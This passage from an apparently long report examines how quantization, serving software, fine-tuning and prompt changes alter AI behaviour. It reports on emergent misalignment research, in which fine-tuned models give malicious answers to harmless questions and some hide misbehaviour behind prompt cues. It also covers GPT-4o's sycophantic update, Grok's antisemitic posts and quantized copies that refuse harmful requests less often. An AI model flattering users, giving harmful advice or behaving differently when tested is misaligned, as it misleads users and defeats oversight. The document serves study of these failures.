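where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A decision whose margin equals σ has a 16% chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 2σ has a chance of about 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below 2σ. One 4-bit judge changed 6.37% of its verdicts while its accuracy moved by 0.07 points.

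An engineer has to run the quantized model on some examples to measure σ before using the formula. The formula gives only the chance of a flip, and a decision with a low chance can still flip. One 4-bit version of Clef changed 28 of the 19,233 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence.

### Refusals after quantization

Developers usually test the original model for safety, but many people run a quantized copy made by someone else. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format to see whether copies that still wrote well also still refused harmful requests. In nine of them, the copy's quality score was higher than the original's or within two points of it, but its refusal rate was 12 to 68 percentage points lower.

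The study is limited because its largest models had about seven billion weights and other AI models judged the answers. In the two worst cases, the quality score rose by more than eight points after compression, which suggests that the score was a crude measure. But the fall in refusals also appeared with a second, stronger judge. An operator who looked only at the quality score would have approved the copies in those two cases.

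Kadadekar also tried four methods of detecting the dangerous copies from signs inside the models, including the pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with refusal. None of them worked reliably. Changes in the wording of refusals were a better indicator, though Kadadekar tuned that test on the same models it was tested on.

Quantization sometimes makes a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models of three to four billion weights. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Quantization made another model, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to continue a harmful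 answer that Kaya had started for it, and the third model showed no clear change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. He took the rounding errors, the differences between the original weights and their quantized values, and shuffled them among the weights. The shuffled errors moved the refusal rate up or down by a few points, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the unshuffled errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them roughly halved it. These results are unusually good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding errors caused the shifts.

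The real error moved the models' internal activity along the direction linked to refusal, but the same shift appeared in other quantized versions that refused as often as before, so it does not yet explain the change in refusals. The number of bits does not predict the result either. A popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M changed neither of the models that had shifted in Kaya's study and altered refusals by less than three points in Kadadekar's, but other 4-bit formats had large effects.

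The choice of serving program can affect a model's safety even without quantization. In tests by Pape and colleagues, one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

### One model at many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can offer the model as a service on its own chips and software. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 hosts on one Chinese platform offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1 models in late 2025. They compared speed, reliability and price rather than the quality of the answers, and concluded that a model's name does not fully describe the service a customer gets.

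The quality of a model's answers can also differ between hosts. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the same competition mathematics test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several hosts. Willison (2025) listed the typical scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

| Host | First results | By 20 August |
|---|---|---|
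| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI's low score was probably due to compression, since it advertised heavily compressed models. Microsoft traced Azure's shortfall to an old version of vLLM that always used medium reasoning effort, even when customers requested low or high. The gap disappeared after Microsoft updated the software. Nobody had explained Amazon's lower score when Willison wrote.

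Azure's fault would have been hard to detect from one answer, since a model on medium effort still reasons and often gets the problem right. It became visible because other hosts were running the same weights, so their results could be compared with Azure's. Anthropic's customers had no outside host to compare with, but some could have compared Anthropic's own service with the versions of Claude sold through Amazon and Google, which the second and third faults did not affect.

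Settings and prompt formats account for other cases. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, received reports of odd test scores after it released K2 Thinking. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many came from people who had used the wrong sampling settings, but the company also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer whose copy of Kimi K2 called tools unreliably fixed the problem with an updated chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

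A customer can sometimes check a host from outside. *DiFR* tested five public services for a small Llama model by comparing each service's greedy answers with those of a BF16 copy run on the team's own machine. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit version, and its answers differed about as much as an 8-bit version's would. Three other hosts' answers differed more. The test shows that their configurations differed in some way, but it cannot show how, or whether the answers were worse.

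### How long the tracing took

Anthropic did not predict any of its three faults. It was slowest to detect the routing fault, which began on 5 August. The company opened its investigation only in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached Amazon's platform two weeks later. The fault that corrupted output lasted eight days at most.

Anthropic's engineers took about eight months, from December 2024 to August 2025, to explain the mismatch between the two precisions, because the workaround had removed the symptom and made an explanation much less urgent. They dealt with the compiler fault faster, withdrawing the new code from Haiku 3.5 about ten days after releasing it. They acted on Opus 3 because users' reports fitted the same fault, and on Sonnet 4 only because they suspected the fault, which they never reproduced there.

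Anthropic eventually found the cause of all three faults, but explained some more fully than others. It did not say why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. When it published its account on 17 September, it was still working with the compiler team on a fix. It could still protect users, because it could go back to the earlier code without knowing why the new code failed.

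Undoing a change does not help with the differences between vLLM restarts, because the operator has not changed anything. Blagojevich and Sunderland easily detected these differences by comparing answers one at a time, but after three starts they had still not found the cause.

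## Components added to a model

Operators usually want a model's answers to stay the same when they replace a chip or update the serving software, but they add a component to change the answers, for instance so that the model writes in a house style or looks up a customer's order. The difficulty is finding out what else has changed besides what they intended.

### Where a component acts

Fine-tuning acts on the weights. It continues a model's training on new examples, often a few thousand, which makes similar answers more probable. An adapter does much the same with fewer numbers. A common kind, called LoRA, leaves an original matrix of weights W alone and adds a correction to it:

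W′ = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Every token of every request passes through W′, even when the request is nothing like the training examples, so the adapter's small size does not confine it to one topic.

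A system prompt, a memory or a retrieved document adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. That text comes before the model's answer and can affect every word of it.

Filters and tools act on the output. A filter reads what the model has written and blocks or replaces it. A tool turns the model's text into an action, such as running a program or sending an email. The result usually goes back to the model as more text, so a tool also affects the input.

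| Where it acts | Examples | How an operator undoes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning, adapter | Restore the saved weights or remove the adapter | Training data that the altered model wrote |
| Input | System prompt, memory, retrieved documents | Delete the text | Notes that the system stored because of it |
| Output and actions | Filter, tool | Switch it off | Emails sent, files deleted |

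Developers can often pursue one aim by changing several parts of an AI system. When Anthropic wanted its model Claude Opus 4.7 to write less, it changed the training, the system prompt and how its product displayed the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One line in the system prompt had a side effect that the company had not expected.

### How many combinations there are

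An interaction is an effect that appears only when two or more changes are present together. Let m be a score on some test, with m(0) for the plain model, m(A) and m(B) for the model with one component, and m(AB) for the model with both. The interaction between A and B is

I = m(AB) − m(A) − m(B) + m(0)

Suppose a help-desk assistant answers 80% of questions correctly. Adding only a memory raises this to 84%, and adding only an instruction to be brief leaves it at 80%. If the two did not interact, the assistant with both would score 84%. If it scores 75% instead, the interaction is −9 points, and testing each component separately could not have revealed it.

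A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. With 12 components, there are 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations. At one hour per test, testing every pair would take less than three days, and testing every combination would take about 170 days. A thirteenth component would roughly double the number of combinations, to 8,178.

These figures count possible interactions, most of which may not occur. However, they count each component only as on or off, even though a system prompt can have any wording.

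A quicker method removes one component at a time from the complete system, which takes 12 tests. It fails when two components cause the same problem, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Thompson's search for the essential cells of his evolved circuit failed in a similar way, because holding a single cell fixed had too little effect to notice.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

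In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues, all engineers at Google, gave the best-known statement of the idea that such effects are normal. They called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Sculley and colleagues argue that changing one input can change how a model uses the others. For example, a model might predict house prices from floor area and number of rooms. If an engineer removes the floor area and retrains the model, the number of rooms will probably get more weight, because larger houses tend to have more rooms, even though the engineer didn't change that weight directly. The paper extends the principle to training settings, the selection of data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

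Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. In the house-price example, the other weight changes only because the engineer retrains the model. If the weights stay fixed and the prediction is a weighted sum,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

then raising x₁ by one always adds w₁, whatever x₂ is, so the two inputs do not interact. A language model is not a simple weighted sum, and its inputs can interact even when its weights are fixed. But a filter that can only block finished answers does not alter how the model writes them.

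Sculley and colleagues also describe ways to contain the problem. One is to train several models separately and combine their predictions, but the combination can still behave unexpectedly. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote. The vote is right 89.6% of the time. An engineer then improves the first model to 85% and leaves the other two unchanged, but all the first model's remaining mistakes fall on questions that the second also gets wrong. The vote's accuracy drops to 84%.

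Another suggestion is to freeze a copy of any input that another team supplies, and to update it only after someone has checked the new version. The check matters even when the new version is better. A model trained on a sensor that reads two degrees too high has learned to allow for the error, so correcting the sensor will make the model wrong. The drawback is that frozen copies go out of date.

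Ordinary software limits interactions by dividing a program into parts that communicate only through narrow, defined channels. Designers of AI systems can do some of this too. They can run a filter as a separate program that receives only the final text. They can load an adapter only for the requests that need it, so that it cannot affect others. They can also use ordinary code to let a tool read a calendar but not edit it, a restriction that no prompt can change.

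These barriers don't extend inside the model. Its context window, the text it can process at once, holds the system prompt, the memory, the retrieved documents and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. The attention step can relate any token to any earlier one, whichever component supplied it. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore change how the model follows an instruction in the system prompt. Developers train models to give some of this text priority, which makes the models more likely to obey it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

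Shared weights also weaken the protection. A model uses the same weights for programming, medicine and manners, so training on one subject can alter its answers on another.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow task, its answers to unrelated questions became malicious. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their study in January 2026.

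*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly, and calling for the end of humanity.

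*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two control experiments in which the effect did not arise. In the first, the training examples contained secure code, which suggests that fine-tuning on code does not produce the effect by itself. In the second, the examples presented insecure code as educational, so the effect depended on the context in which the model learned to write the code as well as on the code's weaknesses.

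The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of cases and the original model in 0%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. However, the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even 6% is a clear increase over the original model, which had shown none of this behaviour, but most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable.

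### When the effect occurs

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any of the eight fields caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

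Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Here the grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model never saw bad advice written by someone else.

Fine-tuning on human-written text seems less dangerous than fine-tuning on model-generated text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that model-generated question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. The format of the data therefore matters as well as its subject.

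The effect of fine-tuning also differs greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Only this model and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs. Three others showed it in one of the two, so a single run of those models could have shown the effect or missed it.

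The two consistently affected models were large, with 671 and 235 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, though this includes GPT-4o, whose size they took from an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size across eight models and 13 sets of training data, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. The two studies are compatible on insecure code, because training on it produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions in the smaller models of Domingues and colleagues. They are harder to reconcile on other kinds of data, since Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size after medical fine-tuning, whereas the most susceptible model in the other study had 14 billion weights.

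That model had also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability more than misalignment. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed with any of the 13 datasets, and its misalignment rate moved only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited the adapter's effect, because the adapter could alter the attention step in only 16 of 64 layers.

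The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than its secure-code twin. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill. A copy that is not measurably worse may still be unsafe, because a test of 240 sentences can miss a small or rare effect. An engineer also has to test every saved copy to know when to stop.

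Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 200 harmless examples and removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that much of a similar recovery came from an unintended difference in the length of the training answers. They alternated between training a model on good and bad financial advice. It recovered after just 40 good examples and seemed to resist a second round of bad advice, but they then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they had matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they retrained it on bad advice.

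An engineer can also miss the effect by choosing the wrong test. Rao and colleagues ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests and saw no strong signal, because emergent misalignment mostly consists of harmful answers to harmless questions. Domingues and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight original questions but had become more discriminatory on a separate test.

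Some attempted fixes make misbehaviour even harder to detect. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models given such fixes passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. The misbehaviour depends on both the weights and the input, so a test without those cues cannot reveal it.

Researchers have linked the effect to internal features that represent malicious characters, but they still disagree about why narrow training changes behaviour so broadly. For now, an engineer can predict that training on bad advice is risky, but they have to train and test a particular model to learn what it will do.

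### Flattery in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues used data that anyone would expect to do some harm. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o combined changes that had each looked like an improvement. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. The update it describes included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

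Two changes to a model can each pass a test alone but fail it together. In reinforcement learning, the software adds up several reward signals and makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 10 points more than a flattering one, and two new signals each give the flattering answer 6 points more. The frank answer still scores 4 points higher if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher if both are added. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI identified only one new reward.

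OpenAI evaluated the combined model, not just its parts. The evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

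OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The company traced the problem to the update as a whole, which it could reverse, but did not establish how much each change contributed.

### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

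The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then deleted the old code and restructured the system.

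Sculley and colleagues had warned about leftover code ten years earlier. Their example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Other evidence complicates xAI's explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours editing the system prompt to try to keep Grok away from two political extremes, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model (the underlying trained model). Maginative reproduced his post alongside the company's explanation.

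Both accounts may be partly right. Removing the old instructions could stop the posts even if those instructions led only a model with certain tendencies to write them. That the fault was independent of the model is a stronger claim, and to support it xAI would have to give the same instructions to a different model and get similar posts.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a second episode of overlapping faults in the spring of 2026. This time the causes were in components of its programming tool, Claude Code, rather than in the serving software.

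| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less capable answers, but faster |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Lowering the effort was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had measured a slight loss of ability beforehand and told users about the change, but misjudged how much they would mind.

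To save money, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the reuse of stored computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Someone investigating only those complaints would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the model's memory.

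The code had passed human and AI review and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, much as a workaround had hidden the compiler fault in 2025. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

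The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. The company says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing a single line shows its effect when all the others are present, but not which of them it interacted with.

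The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Users noticed it before Anthropic could reproduce it. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from studying a problem first towards editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely. Some users felt that the company had dismissed their complaints, including one who still did not trust its explanation (Fortune, 2026).

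### Goblins

Of these cases, the one that took the longest to explain involved goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, a researcher asked for a check on how often the model mentioned them. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise did not seem alarming, and no one pursued it until GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase a few months later.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the decisive clue was that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This was one of several personalities on offer, and its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

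The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets engineers checked, this reward tended to give answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other answers to the same problem, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The reward changed weights that the model uses whether or not the prompt is present. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. It had reused some model-written data for training, so a habit could pass from one model to the next.

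OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool to suppress the mentions, which hides the habit in that product without removing it from the model's weights.

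### How quickly the companies found the causes

One could reply that these cases show tracing at work, since the companies found a cause each time, mostly within days or weeks.

| Case | Change went live | Company acted | Company explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Grok's posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | By 13 July 2025 |
| Claude Code | 4 March to 16 April 2026 | 7–20 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
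| Goblins | By November 2025 | March 2026 | 29 April 2026 |

The reply is right that none of these changes was untraceable in principle. It is strongest for the bug in Claude Code, where Anthropic could trace each step from the faulty code to the forgetful answers. OpenAI also explains the goblins well, though its evidence is mostly statistical and it reports no results from a model trained without the reward.

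The list is a biased sample, however, because companies write such accounts about problems that people noticed and engineers solved. They would rarely publish an explanation of a change that nobody noticed or that engineers gave up on, so these cases cannot show what share of changes anyone can trace.

The companies also mostly failed to predict these effects. Anthropic foresaw some loss from the lower reasoning effort, but none of the companies foresaw the other effects, and the release tests at OpenAI and Anthropic did not reveal them. Explaining a fault quickly limits how long it lasts but does not undo what it has already caused. Grok's posts spread during the 16 hours its fault lasted, and a system with tools could take other actions in that time as well as write.

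A quick fix required an earlier version to return to, as it had for Anthropic's faults in 2025. OpenAI had such a version for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 had picked up its goblin habit during training. Removing the habit from the weights would have required more training.

Mentions of the word "goblin" were easy to count once someone thought to do it, but a slightly greater readiness to agree with a user's bad plan is harder to detect because there is no particular word to search for.

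## What several engineers know and what their documents leave out

OpenAI could connect the goblins to a reward because its engineers still had the reward and the training data to check. Engineers looking for a cause have rarely made every change themselves, so they depend on what their colleagues wrote down. Three kinds of gaps in those records can leave them without the fact they need.

An unwritten fact is one that somebody knew but never recorded. An engineer might set a time limit of 30 seconds because one customer's database is slow, but write down only the number. A misplaced fact is written down somewhere the next engineer doesn't look, such as an old chat message or another team's files. An unowned fact is about a combination of changes that nobody was responsible for, so nobody recorded it.

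Engineers can close the first two gaps by writing more down and keeping records in one place. This does not help with an unowned fact, because nobody knows it until someone discovers it by thinking about the whole system or testing it.

### Three true notes

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. The model accepts at most 8,000 tokens of input. The input starts with a 1,000-token system prompt, which includes a rule never to ask for card numbers. The longest conversations add 5,000 tokens, which leaves 2,000 free. Three engineers then each make one change.

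| Engineer | Change | Note | Longest input with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A memory of earlier visits | "Adds up to 1,500 tokens after the system prompt" | 7,500 tokens |
| Ben | Extracts from product manuals | "Adds up to 1,500 tokens after the system prompt" | 7,500 tokens |
| Chloe | New handling of overlong input | "Above 8,000 tokens, the software now deletes text from the start until the rest fits. It used to return an error" | 6,000 tokens |

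Each note describes its author's change accurately and completely. But with all three changes in place, the longest input is 9,000 tokens. The software deletes the first 1,000, which are the system prompt, and the assistant keeps running without its rule about card numbers.

No two of the changes have this effect. Ana's and Ben's changes together also reach 9,000 tokens, but without Chloe's the customer sees an error message and will probably complain. Chloe's change with just one of the others never reaches the limit. The shop could therefore test each change alone and every pair and still not see the rule disappear.

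Someone who read all three notes and knew how long the conversations were could find the problem by adding up the token counts. This works only because token use is additive. If Ben's manuals instead changed how the model interpreted Ana's memories, no calculation from the notes would reveal it, and the shop would have to run the components together to find out.

The shop could make one person responsible for the whole input and write down a requirement that the input always contain the system prompt. An automatic test of that requirement on the longest possible input would fail as soon as anyone made the last of the three changes.

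### Programs that outgrow their makers

Computer scientists worried about such gaps long before language models existed. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (Weizenbaum, 1976), describes a programmer who almost never documents his work and whose programs only he understands. Weizenbaum was an MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA.

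In another chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", Weizenbaum made a broader argument that does not depend on careless individuals. Teams build large programs over many years. By the time an organisation cannot do without such a program, most of the people who wrote it have left or moved to other work, and no person or small group understands all of it.

The argument depends on the remaining programmers not learning how the program works, and *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (Minsky, 1967) gives one reason why they might not. Minsky's example is a program for a puzzle in which missionaries must avoid being eaten. If the program lets a missionary be eaten, a programmer can study it thoroughly and fix the real fault, or can take the quicker course of adding a rule against the situation he imagines went wrong. After many such patches, he loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead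 of know".

Both parts of this account fit cases that have already come up. Anthropic's December 2024 patch removed a symptom before anyone understood it, and xAI blamed Grok's posts on old instructions that should have been removed. But Weizenbaum's conclusion is easy to overstate, because a group can sometimes find out why a system failed even when no single person understands it, as Anthropic's work with the compiler's developers shows.

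The practical danger lies more in how much an organisation relies on a system before anyone tries to trace its behaviour. In the MIT thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) argued that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to the need to trust it. People who cannot check a result have to accept it or stop using the system.

### Could the builders write it all down?

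Weizenbaum's argument depends heavily on departing programmers being unable to leave a full account of what they knew. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that they cannot. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

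He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that the documents alone do not enable a reader to do:

- explain which aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to
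- explain why each part is as it is
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs

Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the full annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Although group B was highly motivated, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The documentation described at length the facilities that made these patches unnecessary. Members of group A spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

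Naur's deeper reason is that people do not recognise resemblances by following rules. If they did, a programmer would need further rules for applying those rules, and so on. He compares it with recognising a face or a tune. He concludes that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still produces useful results, and that nobody can re-establish the theory from the documentation alone.

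Naur's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He criticises the advocates of programming methods for offering no controlled experiments, but he relies on two cases that he or people he knew had experienced. In the second, programmers who had worked on an industrial monitoring system for years could resolve faults that baffled the teams running it. They used the annotated program text as well as their memory, so the text partly explains their success.

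The argument about rules shows that documents cannot replace judgement, but a reader with good judgement may still be able to build an adequate theory from them. Naur partly concedes this when he warns that trying to revive a program takes a lot of work and may produce a theory that differs from the original. An engineer tracing one fault needs much less than a theory of the whole program. Ana, Ben and Chloe's successors would need only the three notes, the length of the system prompt and the lengths of the longest conversations.

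Engineers leave much out of their documents because they dislike stopping to write it down. In *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015) observe that programmers hate to interrupt their work to record why they designed something as they did, and that this frequently leads to errors when others change the software later. They proposed a program that would collect the reasons during the work, so that recording them would "cost less than it's worth". Barn and Clark agree with Naur, arguing that modern software engineering concentrates on methods, notations and descriptions, and should build its tools around programmers' theories instead.

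Neither position quite fits a trained model. Naur assumed that someone once had the theory and might take it with them when they left. Engineers can explain why they chose a model's training data or its number of layers, but nobody has ever been able to explain why each weight has the value it has. Interviewing the people who trained the model would not provide that explanation.

### When many people contribute to a fault

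It is also unclear who is to blame for the missing rule in the shop, since Ana, Ben and Chloe each did their work properly, tested it and described it accurately. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum joins Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in applying her earlier argument to machine learning. She had identified three other barriers to accountability: developers can treat bugs as an unavoidable fact of software, people can blame the computer, and companies can own software without being liable for the harm it does. *The Limits of Computation* recounts a similar complaint Weizenbaum made in 1972, that no human was any longer responsible for what the machine said.

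Nissenbaum's problem is about responsibility, while Weizenbaum's and Naur's are about knowledge, and an organisation can solve one without solving the other. The shop can make a manager answerable for everything the assistant does before anyone knows how its parts interact, which gives the manager a reason to find out.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, had all three kinds of gap. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how it gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada.

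The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a metal target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of its energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

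On an earlier model, the Therac-20, this was prevented by independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and used software for much of what they had done. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the program for the even older Therac-6. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

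The programmer had produced very little documentation when he left AECL in 1986. That year, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration complained that the software specifications and a test plan both appeared to be missing. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors that remained in the software. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

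On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed.

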